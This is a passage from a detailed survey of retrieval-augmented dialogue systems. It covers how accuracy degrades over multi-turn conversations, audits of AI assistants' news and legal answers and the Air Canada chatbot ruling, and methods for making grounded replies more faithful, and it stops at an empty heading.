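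Five runs give only a rough estimate of a percentile, and the simulated user also worded the clues differently each time. One clue about a census appeared in 11 wordings across 15 conversations. Without search, unreliability hardly changed (16.5 to 16.3), even though the user's wording varied there too. This suggests that small changes in wording led the search to return different passages, which changed the answers.

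Even a model with a stable average can become less predictable. Gemma's average fell by only 0.7 points across all conversations, but its unreliability nearly doubled, from 7.6 to 15.0.

### The same effect without retrieval

Handa and Azad adapted their method from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which tested 15 models on 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. None of the tasks used a search engine. When the details of an instruction arrived over several turns, scores fell by an average of 39% and unreliability rose by 112%. When the same reworded details arrived in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original score, so rewording explains little of the drop in scores.

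One of the six tasks did supply knowledge, in the form of about 20 documents that the model had to summarize with citations. GPT-4.1 scored 26.5 with the full request, 26.8 with all the details in one message, and 13.3 with the details spread over several turns. The score covers both how much relevant information the summary includes and how accurate its citations are, so it is the closest either study comes to measuring faithfulness.

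Laban and colleagues found that models often answered before they had enough information, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their earlier wrong answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns. Splitting an instruction into two parts was enough to cause the problem in both models tested.

Most of the difference between the 39% and 11.7% figures probably comes from the studies' tasks and models, since models without search lost 17% on Handa and Azad's questions. A model may be able to guess a factual answer from half the clues, but a program it writes must meet every requirement at once. The two figures therefore don't show that retrieval protects a system.

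The effect also depends on whether the turns form a single task. When Laban and colleagues had two models translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, the scores didn't drop, because the models could translate each part separately. Many grounded conversations are closer to this case, because the user asks a new question at each turn.

Newer models still have the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same benchmark and measured losses from 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. They then replaced the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 50.9% of the failures but spoiled 14.7% of the successes. Some answers would have changed on any rerun, but the average score rose by 2.7 points. Deleting earlier replies could be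 riskier in a RAG system that discards old passages, because those replies may be the only record of what the system found.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) includes a test in which the model searches for information itself. When the user revealed details gradually, GPT-5.5's search score fell from 65 to 46, while it lost only 3 points on maths and 4 on database queries. The 19-point drop may exaggerate the effect, since the test had only 100 questions and the model scored 57 in a more complicated version where the user also changed details and switched tasks.

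### Restating earlier clues

Laban and colleagues found that repeating details scattered across turns recovered only part of the lost performance. GPT-4o scored 93.0 with full instructions and 59.1 with the details spread over turns. Repeating all earlier details at every turn raised the lower score to 65.3, and adding one final message with all the details raised it to 76.6. A real system can't easily use a final summary, because the last message can't be identified in advance.

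With retrieval, repetition also changes the search query. Handa and Azad tested three models, using only the latest message as the query. A final summary recovered between 92% and 123% of the loss for HippoRAG, LightRAG and ToG-2, the methods that extract names or keywords first. Recovery above 100% is possible partly because the summary gives the model another attempt. For the other four methods, the summary recovered only 7% to 39%. Repeating the clues at every turn worked about as well for the first group, but made BM25 perform worse than it did with no repetition.

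A summary can therefore help the language model and still be a poor search query. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) reports that using a separate model to turn the user's messages into explicit instructions also reduces the loss. Training may help too. In *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026), small models learned from their own answers to fully stated maths problems and then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message scores when the details arrived gradually. That experiment had no search step, so it doesn't show whether the same training would help a model use passages from several searches.

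### Simulated users, small collections and accuracy

Few people would open a conversation by saying they want to know when "a certain series" started. After a wrong guess, the simulated user also just gives another clue and never says "No, I meant Atlanta." The simulation may be harder than real use in these respects, but it is easier in others, because the user stays patient and always provides enough information in the end.

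Studies mostly find that simulated users are too easy to deal with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found that the simulators were too cooperative, which inflated success rates. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o's score on coding and maths conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when a model trained to imitate users replaced an ordinary chatbot to play the user. But in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), simulated users made systems look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

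Handa and Azad's document collections are also small, with 6,324 to 11,693 passages each, far fewer than MTRAG's Wikipedia collection. A vague clue would match more wrong passages in a larger collection, so the search losses could be larger in practice.

Finally, the study measures whether answers are correct, not whether they are faithful to the retrieved knowledge. Its instructions allow the model to answer from memory when the passages don't help, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 42.6 with no passages. In the *Real Housewives* conversation, a retrieved page supported the wrong date that the model gave for the New York series. The model gave the correct date for Atlanta two turns later, when the latest search had returned no page about the series. That answer is faithful if the retrieved knowledge includes passages from earlier turns, but not if it includes only the passages then in the model's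 input.

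## Audits of systems in public and professional use

In an audit, people type questions into a finished product, as a customer would, and judge the replies. Benchmarks instead use fixed collections of documents, and some use simulated users. Auditors can see the reply and its citations, but usually not the passages the search returned. When a reply is wrong, they have to infer whether the source was wrong or outdated, the search missed the right source, or the product found the right source but misreported it.

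### News questions put to four assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to audit AI assistants' news answers for its report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real search queries, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" The broadcasters asked each question in a new chat, after a request to use their own sources where possible. Broadcasters that normally block the assistants from reading their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

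In all, 271 journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for problems with facts, direct quotes, sources and context, for opinions presented as facts, and for value judgements that the assistant had added. An accuracy problem was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader. The table's first two columns come from the report, and the other two are calculated from its counts.

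| | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant factual error (misquotes not included) | Factual errors that misreported the broadcaster's cited content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 61 of 135 |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 77 of 124 |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 67 of 94 |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 83 of 111 |
| *All four* | *45%* | *31%* | *17%* | *288 of 464* |

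Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems but the fewest factual errors, so an answer can be true even if its sources don't support it. The 72% includes answers with no sources at all, so it isn't a rate of unsupported claims. 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. More than half contained phrases like "according to CBC News" with no link, or with a link to another organisation. The EBU suspects that the request to use a particular broadcaster's sources encouraged these attributions, in which case ordinary users would see them less often.

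The last column is the best evidence of where factual errors came from. In 62% of the answers with a significant factual error, the assistant had misreported something from the broadcaster it cited. For example, one ChatGPT answer stated that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's conviction was quashed, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while his appeal was under way. Another stated that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but the Swiss article it cited reported that the EU was reluctant to criticize the country.

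That 62% may be higher than it would be in normal use. The broadcasters had checked that they had published material on the questions, opened their sites and asked for their own content by name, which made the right source easier to find. An assistant can also name a broadcaster without reading its article, as Gemini often did. The other 176 answers can't be sorted because some didn't use the broadcaster's content at all.

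The audit gives examples of the other two kinds of error but no counts. Asked about bird flu, Copilot reported that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. The answer may have been faithful to its source, but it was almost 20 years out of date. In other cases the search apparently missed the right source. For example, Perplexity stated that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had nothing on why people hate Tesla, although RTP had published articles about it. When Perplexity found no report by a Georgian broadcaster that Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't given one.

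Some errors have more than one possible explanation. In late May 2025, a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT named him as the current pope and cited the Wikipedia page about the Finnish broadcaster Yle. The search may have returned no recent articles, or the model may have ignored them and answered from its training data. Copilot made the same error but gave the date of Francis's death in the same reply, so the system had the information and failed to use it.

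Direct quotes are easier to check because their wording can be compared with the source. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotes, 12% had significant errors in the quotes. In one answer, Perplexity changed a union leader's words, quoted by the BBC, from "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" but kept the quotation marks. A score based only on whether the source supports the meaning might miss this error.

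The BBC had run a smaller audit six months earlier, in which 51% of answers had a significant issue. In the second round, 37% of the BBC's own answers did. The difference may overstate the improvement, because the organisers had to fix the second set of questions further in advance and so included fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants find hard. But the first round used paid versions of some products and the second used free ones, which could have the opposite effect. The samples were also small (362 and 237 answers). The EBU (2025) said it would look for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

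The raters also worked for organisations with an interest in the outcome. The broadcasters want more control over how AI companies use their articles, and one of them, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names prevents raters from favouring one product over another, but it doesn't stop them from being too strict with all of them. However, project teams checked that clear evidence supported every issue rated significant.

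### Finding the article behind an excerpt

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University ran a narrower test in February 2025, described in the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers picked ten articles at random from each of 20 news publishers and copied an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to eight AI search tools, making 1,600 queries in total, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They checked by hand whether the article, publisher and address were right.

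The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. They also rarely expressed doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed uncertainty in only 15 answers, and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free versions, but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often.

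Each excerpt came from the article the tool had to name, so a wrong or outdated source can't explain the errors. The researchers used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among its first three results. Most of the failures therefore look like failures to find a page that Google could find.

It is hard to tell why the tools didn't find the right page. They use their own search systems, which may not include everything in Google's index, and many publishers block them. But blocking can't explain all the failures. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot, yet it declined more questions than it answered. Ten allowed Gemini's crawler (the program that collects web pages), but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers whose pages it shouldn't have been able to read. Since the researchers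 couldn't see the search results, they couldn't tell whether the search had returned nothing useful or the model had used the wrong page when the right one was in the results.

Grok 3 sometimes named the right article but made up the link, and 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages. For three of the ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts, Perplexity Pro cited versions republished on other sites. Readers can still check the text in a copy, but the original publisher loses the credit and the visit.

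Few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt, and the researchers ran each query only once, so these error rates are of little use for estimating accuracy on everyday questions. They are more useful as evidence that a product with live search can fail at a task that conventional search handles easily, and that it will usually answer anyway.

### Legal research tools

Legal questions are a hard test of retrieval, because a court ruling can match a question closely and still be useless if it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or a later court has overruled it. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which all search legal databases before answering. The companies had advertised this kind of search as a way to avoid hallucinations.

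The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they couldn't choose questions based on the results. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exam preparation, and 70 were about a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 22 contained a false assumption, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. They ran the test between March and May 2024. Three people with legal expertise graded the replies, and a fourth independently regraded 48 of them, agreeing on 85.4% (Cohen's kappa of 0.77).

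Magesh and colleagues count a reply as a hallucination if it contains a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support the claim. The support must come from law that applies. If the search returns an overruled case and the reply repeats it accurately, they count the reply as a hallucination even though it is faithful to the retrieved text. They count a refusal, or a correct answer without citations, as incomplete.

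By this standard, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw on 33%. GPT-4, which had no search, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), a review on a legal research website. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, but it gave incomplete answers to 62% and accurate ones to only 19%. Its complete answers were therefore almost as likely to be hallucinations as to be accurate. It gave so many incomplete answers because it searches only articles written by the company's own lawyers, not court rulings or statutes.

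Magesh and colleagues could investigate causes further than the news audits did because the three products list the documents they retrieved. They compared each hallucinated reply with its documents and recorded what had probably contributed to the error. A reply can have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

| Share of hallucinated replies | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
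|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The reply relied on a source that doesn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model made an error of reasoning or fact | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares by the hallucination rates gives the percentage of all questions on which each type of error contributed to a hallucination. A missed source contributed on about 8% of Lexis+ AI's questions (0.47 × 17%) and 7% of Westlaw's (0.20 × 33%). Errors of reasoning or fact contributed on about 5% and 20%, respectively. Poor retrieval therefore contributed to hallucinations about equally often in the two products, and Westlaw's higher total came mostly from how its model used the documents. Westlaw's answers were also much longer, averaging 350 words against 219, which gave it more chances to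 make a mistake.

The table covers only hallucinated replies, so this comparison leaves out failed searches that led to a refusal. The true rate of retrieval failure could be higher for all three products.

The researchers attributed one error to a failed search. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, Lexis+ AI used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term that sounds similar. In another example, Westlaw had the right case about the online game *Second Life* and a passage describing an announcement by the game's owner, but its reply presented the announcement as the court's own view.

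Replies based on inapplicable sources are harder to classify. Lexis+ AI answered a question about deadlines in bankruptcy cases with a case about deadlines in tax court. The excerpt it received might not have mentioned tax court, or the model might have ignored that detail. Magesh and colleagues couldn't tell which had happened, because the product lists whole documents without showing which parts reached the model. Ask Practical Law AI applied a standard for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned, although all three articles it cited discuss the reversal and one mentions it in the title. The cause is unclear here too, because the text the model received may have left the reversal out.

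Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out those to cases it has flagged as bad law. If so, the citation is missing when the reader most needs to check the answer.

The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, since those are the ones that need research, and only the companies know what their customers ask. The 17% and 33% therefore don't estimate how often lawyers receive a bad answer. The products have also changed, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the findings appear to concern older versions. The comparison between causes may remain valid longer than the rates, but it too depends on the search engine and model each company used in spring 2024.

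### A chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares

Errors by service chatbots seldom leave a public record, but *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, documents one. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel.

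Moffatt booked two flights for about 1,630 Canadian dollars, applied within the deadline, and spent months asking for a partial refund. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told a customer.

The tribunal rejected this. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot's replies, and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's reply linked to the right source, which contradicted it, but the tribunal found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 dollars in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02 dollars.

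The reply was incorrect and unfaithful to the page it linked to, but nobody outside Air Canada knows whether the chatbot retrieved anything or, if it did, whether the reply was faithful to it. According to the decision, the airline gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was. The conversation took place about three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the reply may well have been prewritten text that was wrong or out of date. The record doesn't establish that a language model was involved, although people often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination.

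### What auditors can and can't measure

Audits catch errors that arise when facts change. Francis was the correct answer to "Who is the Pope?" until April 2025, and a benchmark built before then would still have counted it as correct afterwards. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers in the EBU audit about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. A death toll rises as rescuers find more victims, so a live search can return articles that disagree even though each was correct when published. Audits also record made-up links and false claims that a publisher has not covered a story, which a score based on supplied passages would miss.

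An audit measures the combined result of search and writing, so an auditor who finds that 80% of replies are good cannot tell from that figure which part needs improvement. The search might always find the evidence while the model uses it well 80% of the time, in which case the product needs a better model. Or the product might need a better search engine, because the search finds the evidence for only 75% of questions, while the model uses it perfectly and also gives good replies to a fifth of the remaining questions.

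A list of retrieved documents narrows the possibilities, as it did for the legal tools, but a list of links on a news answer is less informative. For one question, Perplexity listed nine articles from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three, and the others included reports on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak. A model may also generate a claim from its training and then add a citation, which Wallat and colleagues found to be common. Links therefore don't prove which sources a model used, and it may have used some that aren't linked.

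Asking the same question again with the right passage supplied would separate the causes. Auditors can approximate this by pasting the right article into the chat, although the product may still run its own search. None of the three audits included this step. It would have been especially useful for the news answers, because the broadcasters knew which of their articles were relevant.

Auditors also can't prevent a product from changing before they publish. Lexis+ AI's replies changed while Magesh and colleagues were testing it. By the time the EBU published its results in October 2025, ChatGPT's free version had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Journalists reported that checking a single answer could take several hours, so a large audit will often describe a product that has already been replaced. If a later audit finds better results, auditors can't tell what caused the improvement, since the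 company may have changed the model, the search engine or both.

None of the audits tested follow-up questions. The EBU's journalists opened a new chat for every question, the legal questions could each be understood on their own, and each of the Tow Center's queries contained the whole excerpt. In benchmarks, retrieval is much worse on follow-up questions, so an audit of single questions may make a chatbot look better than it would in a long conversation.

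The operator of a chatbot can avoid most of these limits by logging the search query, the passages, the model version and the reply for each turn. Such logs let Naveed and colleagues trace wrong answers to particular stages in open-source systems. Researchers who run their own public service, as the developers of GLM-Dialog did, can collect the same records from real users. Someone still has to judge whether the search found the right passages, because the logs include only the passages it returned.

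## Attempts to make dialogue models cope with imperfect knowledge

Fixing bad replies can help show what caused them. If a better search query improves the replies, the search was partly at fault. If a retrained model writes better replies from the same search results, the reply-writing step was partly at fault. This reasoning works only when experimenters change one step at a time and test the system on the kind of knowledge it will be given in use.

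### Methods that assume the gold knowledge

Elastic Weight Removal, the method for which Daheim and colleagues left out retrieval, tries to reduce hallucination by editing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. It starts with a model that has learned ordinary dialogue. A copy of this model, the "anti-expert", gets extra training on bad examples. Where a benchmark has no labelled hallucinations, Daheim and colleagues make bad examples by pairing each reply with the knowledge from a random other conversation. The method then subtracts what the anti-expert learned:

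new weight = (λ₀f₀θ₀ − λ₁f₁τ) ÷ (λ₀f₀ + λ₁f₁)

Here θ₀ is a weight in the dialogue model and τ is how much it changed in the anti-expert. f₀ estimates how much the weight matters for normal replies, f₁ estimates how much it matters for hallucinated ones, and λ₀ and λ₁ set the strength of the edit. If a weight of 1.0 rose by 0.2 in the anti-expert, and λ₀ and λ₁ are both 1, then the new weight is 0.88 when f₀ is 9 and f₁ is 1, and −0.08 when f₀ is 1 and f₁ is 9. The method mostly preserves the weights that matter for dialogue and changes those that matter for hallucination.

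Three experts checked replies on Wizard of Wikipedia against the gold sentence. They judged 72.3% of the original model's replies fully supported, compared with 85.5% for a model with control markers meant to elicit supported replies, and 96.8% when Daheim and colleagues added weight removal to the control markers. The edited model runs as fast as the original. But it copied more, with its paraphrasing score falling from 1.19 to 1.08 on a scale from 1 to 2, and it responded less well to its partner, with its cooperation score falling from 1.74 to 1.50 on a scale from 1 to 3. A version that also encouraged rephrasing raised the paraphrasing score to 1.25, but only 75.1% of its replies were fully supported.

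A second method repairs replies after the model has written them. Jang, Son and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Utterance Refining Method by Entity Mining for Faithful Knowledge Grounded Conversations*, score each draft with an entailment model. If the score is below 0.5, a second model rewrites the draft. The second model is also trained to identify the names of people, places and organisations in the knowledge, which helps it use the right ones in the reply. In one example, the draft named a film director who doesn't appear in the gold sentence, and the rewrite instead listed the director's awards, which the gold sentence mentions.

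The average entailment score rose from 0.60 to 0.83 on conversations about landmarks, from 0.26 to 0.40 on CMU_DoG, and from 0.84 to 0.87 on Wizard of Wikipedia. The same scorer was used to choose which drafts to rewrite, so its scores aren't an independent check, but human raters also preferred most of the rewrites. The rewritten replies were less varied.

Both studies supplied gold knowledge in every test. Daheim and colleagues leave retrieval-augmented models to future work, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their refiner may depend on how well the retriever performs. This is a concern because the refiner receives the knowledge and the draft but not the conversation, so it can't check whether the knowledge fits the question. If the search returned the fan page with the wrong month for Barry Allen's debut, the refiner could replace the correct month, October, with November.

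A model that follows the retrieved text more closely should give better replies when the search finds the right evidence, but it may do worse when the search fails. Suppose the search finds the evidence for 60% of questions, and a faithfulness method raises the chance of a good reply to those questions from 0.80 to 0.95. If the method also makes the model repeat misleading passages, so that the chance of a good reply to the remaining questions falls from 0.30 to 0.10, overall success rises only from 0.60 to 0.61. These numbers are invented, but neither study rules out such a result.

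### GLM-Dialog and training on unhelpful snippets

An early attempt to train a dialogue model for real search results came from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GLM-Dialog*. Their model, with 10 billion parameters, chats in Chinese and searches the web before each reply:

1. The model reads the conversation and writes a search query.
2. A search engine runs the query, and the system keeps only the top result.
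3. The same model writes a reply from the conversation and that result.

The top search result is often useless. For example, a greeting doesn't require any facts, and a search for the Hugo Award may return a page about Victor Hugo. Zhang and colleagues therefore deliberately included unhelpful snippets in the training data.

The model first learned to chat from millions of social media conversations. It then trained on benchmarks that come with knowledge and on 800,000 live chatbot conversations that had no knowledge attached. To supply it, a program linked names in the chatbot conversations to Wikipedia entries and added the entries' descriptions. It also added descriptions of entries it rated as unlikely matches, and labelled these descriptions unhelpful. They are realistic noise because a wrong entry with a similar name is a typical search error.

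In this second stage, the model learned two tasks together. Training maximised

log P(reply | conversation, snippets) + λ Σ [lᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − lᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)].

The first part rewards the model for writing the human reply. In the second, lᵢ is 1 if snippet i is useful and 0 if it isn't, and pᵢ is the model's estimate of the chance that it is useful. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 1, which gives the two parts equal weight. The finished system always passes the top result to the writing step, whatever its pᵢ, and relies on the training to make the model ignore a bad one.

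Finally, Zhang and colleagues put the model online with web search and kept the conversations in which the model rated the search result useful. They had people select the good ones, then trained the model on those too.

To see which parts mattered, they had each version of the system write the last reply in the same 100 conversations. Human raters scored the replies for hallucination, and lower scores are better:

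| Version | Hallucination score |
|---|---|
| Full GLM-Dialog | 0.107 |
| Without the extra online conversations | 0.137 |
| Also without the usefulness prediction | 0.167 |
| Also without knowledge in the chatbot conversations | 0.223 |
| Without any of the second training stage | 0.293 |
| Full system, but searching with the user's message as typed | 0.190 |
| Separate filter that decides beforehand whether knowledge is needed | 0.217 |
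| Original language model with the same search results | 0.227 |

Adding the usefulness prediction alone lowered the hallucination score from 0.167 to 0.137, and adding the extra conversations lowered it to 0.107. If three people rated each reply, as in the paper's other tests, each drop is a difference of 9 points over 300 ratings, so chance could explain a good part of it. The combined drop is more convincing. Informativeness rose from 1.63 to 1.84 over the same two steps, so the model didn't reduce hallucination by saying less.

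Zhang and colleagues attribute the filter's poor result to its tendency to discard knowledge that the reply needed. Even the version with neither a filter nor the usefulness prediction did better, at 0.167. In this system, discarding a useful snippet may have done more harm than keeping a useless one.

The search query mattered at least as much as the noise training. When the system searched with the user's message as typed, the score went from 0.107 to 0.190, a larger change than the one from removing both the usefulness prediction and the extra conversations. Both the search and the writing step therefore contributed to the problem.

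In live chats on factual topics, GLM-Dialog hallucinated about as rarely as PLATO-2, a chatbot that doesn't search (0.134 against 0.129), and its replies were more informative. In small talk, GLM-Dialog hallucinated more, scoring 0.127 against PLATO-2's 0.068. The two models differ in many ways, but supplying GLM-Dialog with a web page on every turn may well have hurt in chats that needed no facts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the search results were often not relevant enough. Searching also slowed responses, which took 4.22 seconds on average, against 2.25 for the original language model without search.

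GLM-Dialog was trained on inputs of at most 512 tokens, so its results are weak evidence of how a current model would handle five long passages. But training on noise has also worked elsewhere. EnCo used a similar method and roughly halved the damage from bad triples.

### Using the conversation to judge the knowledge

A relevant sentence can also contain noise. Zheng, Milic-Frayling and Zhou (2021), in *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation with Term-level De-noising*, give each word of the knowledge a weight between 0 and 1. The weights should favour words that belong in the reply, but the reply hasn't been written yet, so the model learns to predict vectors that resemble those of the human reply from the user's message. It compares each word of the knowledge with these vectors and gives lower weights to words that match poorly.

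When the model labelled a word as noise, it was right 92% of the time. A program that called every word noise would be right about 88% of the time, because only about 12% of the words in a 30-word input occurred in the human reply. When the model labelled a word as useful, it was right 50% of the time, well above the 12% from guessing, but it found only 32% of the useful words.

Zheng and colleagues tested word weighting with the same knowledge sentences as an earlier model. It raised a measure of similarity to the human reply from 8.45 to 8.66 on familiar topics and from 7.02 to 7.92 on new ones. They didn't measure faithfulness, and lowering the weight of a word such as "not" could reverse a sentence's meaning.

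One of their failures shows the limits of ignoring noise. A user remarked, "Wow that's interesting. The food world has really diversified." The search returned a sentence about Bow Wow Wow, a 1980s band. The model correctly gave most of the sentence's words low weights, but it then had no relevant information to use and replied, "Yes, it is! It's the world's most popular foods in the world."

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Cause-Effect Look at Alleviating Hallucination of Knowledge-grounded Dialogue Generation*, compare two predictions as the model writes. One uses the knowledge and the whole conversation. The other is counterfactual: it shows what the model would write from the knowledge if it had seen almost none of the conversation (they keep only the last message). Words that score well in the second prediction probably come from the knowledge alone, so the method subtracts it.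 For each token, it picks the one with the highest value of

P(token | conversation, knowledge) − λ · P(token | last message, knowledge).

Suppose the supplied text covers both Flashes, and the model is about to name the comic in which Barry Allen first appeared. With the full conversation, it assigns "Flash" a probability of 0.45 and "Showcase" 0.40. With only the last message, it assigns them 0.40 and 0.20. If λ is 1, subtracting the second probability from the first gives "Flash" a score of 0.05 and "Showcase" 0.20, so the model chooses the correct title, "Showcase".

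However, λ shrinks quickly, from 1 to 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027 over successive tokens, because the reply would otherwise become less fluent. By the third step, "Flash" would again have the higher score, at 0.41 against 0.38. The method can therefore influence how a reply starts, and perhaps its overall direction, but it can do little to correct a name near the end. Yu and colleagues report that it reduced hallucination in Chinese conversations without much harm to other qualities. The method needs no training, but the model has to make two predictions for every token.

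Both methods use the conversation to decide what is relevant. They could reduce the influence of a page about bridges or Jay Garrick, but the fan page is fully relevant to the question and wrong.

### Replacing the search with training

*RA2FD* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2024) avoids retrieval errors by training a model to reply without searching. A "teacher" model, which always receives the gold knowledge, writes five replies to each message in the training data. A "student" model then learns to produce these replies from the conversation alone. To teach the student to prefer the better replies, training penalises it unless the probability it gives a higher-ranked reply exceeds that of a lower-ranked one by a set margin. For customer service conversations about hotels and other local businesses, the student first memorises the answers from a collection of frequently asked questions.

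The table gives Knowledge F1, the word overlap with the gold knowledge, for Mistral 7B on customer service and Llama 2 7B on Wizard of Wikipedia:

| | Customer service | Wikipedia, familiar topics | Wikipedia, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search, ordinary training | 34.9 | 19.2 | 15.6 |
| No search, trained on the teacher's replies | 48.3 | 27.9 | 23.2 |
| With search | 44.6 | 30.0 | 31.0 |

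The student model beat the search system on customer service, where it had about 12,000 entries to learn and the search ranked the right one first only 69% of the time. On Wikipedia, it came close to the search system on familiar topics but fell 7.8 points short on new ones. Training can replace retrieval for a small, fixed body of knowledge, but it works much less well for subjects the model wasn't trained on.

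Higher word overlap doesn't guarantee a right answer. In one example, a user asks whether the Holiday Inn at Fisherman's Wharf has staff who speak French. The gold entry lists seven languages, but the student lists four and names the wrong hotel, a Holiday Inn Express. Zhu and colleagues still present the reply as a complete and accurate list. Human raters scored the student as more faithful than other models without search (3.06 against 2.76 for the next best on customer service, on a scale from 1 to 5), but they didn't compare it with a system that searches.

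Skipping the search made customer service replies about 50 times faster. Much of that speedup comes from the unusually slow search method in the comparison, which took about 30 seconds. On Wikipedia, where the search had only about 70 candidates to compare, the student model was about twice as fast. But without the search, the company has to retrain the model whenever a fact changes, a problem Zhu and colleagues leave open, and users have no passage to check.

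### Better passages for current models

The systems in SemEval-2026 Task 8 mostly leave the language model as it is and try to give it better passages. Reranking has clear but limited benefits. In *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, a language model with 8 billion parameters rescored 1,000 candidates and raised nDCG@5 from 0.484 to 0.548. GPT-4.1 then used the whole conversation to compare the best 20 with one another, which raised the score for the first result from 0.512 to 0.533 but left nDCG@5 at 0.548. The model that writes the answer receives all five top passages, and recent models depend little on their order, so the second reranking may not be worth running.

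Answers in the same system got worse later in the conversation, although retrieval didn't clearly decline, so better passages alone are unlikely to fix long conversations. Restating earlier clues is one remedy for the writing step. Meng and Ilvovsky tried a simpler one, giving the model both the rewritten question and the user's original message. This hardly changed retrieval, but it raised the overall answer score on development data from 0.581 to 0.592. The original message may contain something that the rewriter dropped.

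Filtering out bad text before the search is harder to evaluate. Meng and Ilvovsky removed duplicates, fragments and other poor passages from the collection, which raised nDCG@5 by only 0.004. They also protected every passage that annotators had marked as relevant from removal. A company cleaning its own documents has no such labels and could delete the answer by mistake.

According to Meng and Ilvovsky, the two teams with the best answers from retrieved passages both combined several query rewrites, made-up answers used as queries, word matching, vector search and reranking. One used GPT-4o to write the replies, and the other used Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model. They scored 0.586 and 0.580, so it was possible to do well without a new or especially strong model to write the replies. The results don't show how much each technique contributed.

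Elchafei, Emam and colleagues (2026), in *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, searched for small pieces of text and gave the model the larger sections around them. Their nDCG@5 was 0.427, below the organisers' best baseline of 0.480. The answers are more revealing:

| | Judge score | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Elchafei and colleagues | 0.651 | 0.270 |
| Meng and Ilvovsky | 0.598 | 0.729 |

The judge rated the first system's answers slightly higher, but the retrieved passages supported them far less. That system's language model may have made up for poor retrieval by using what it learned in training. The two systems also differ in their search engines, models and prompts, so the result doesn't show that larger sections are a bad idea.

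### Repeated search

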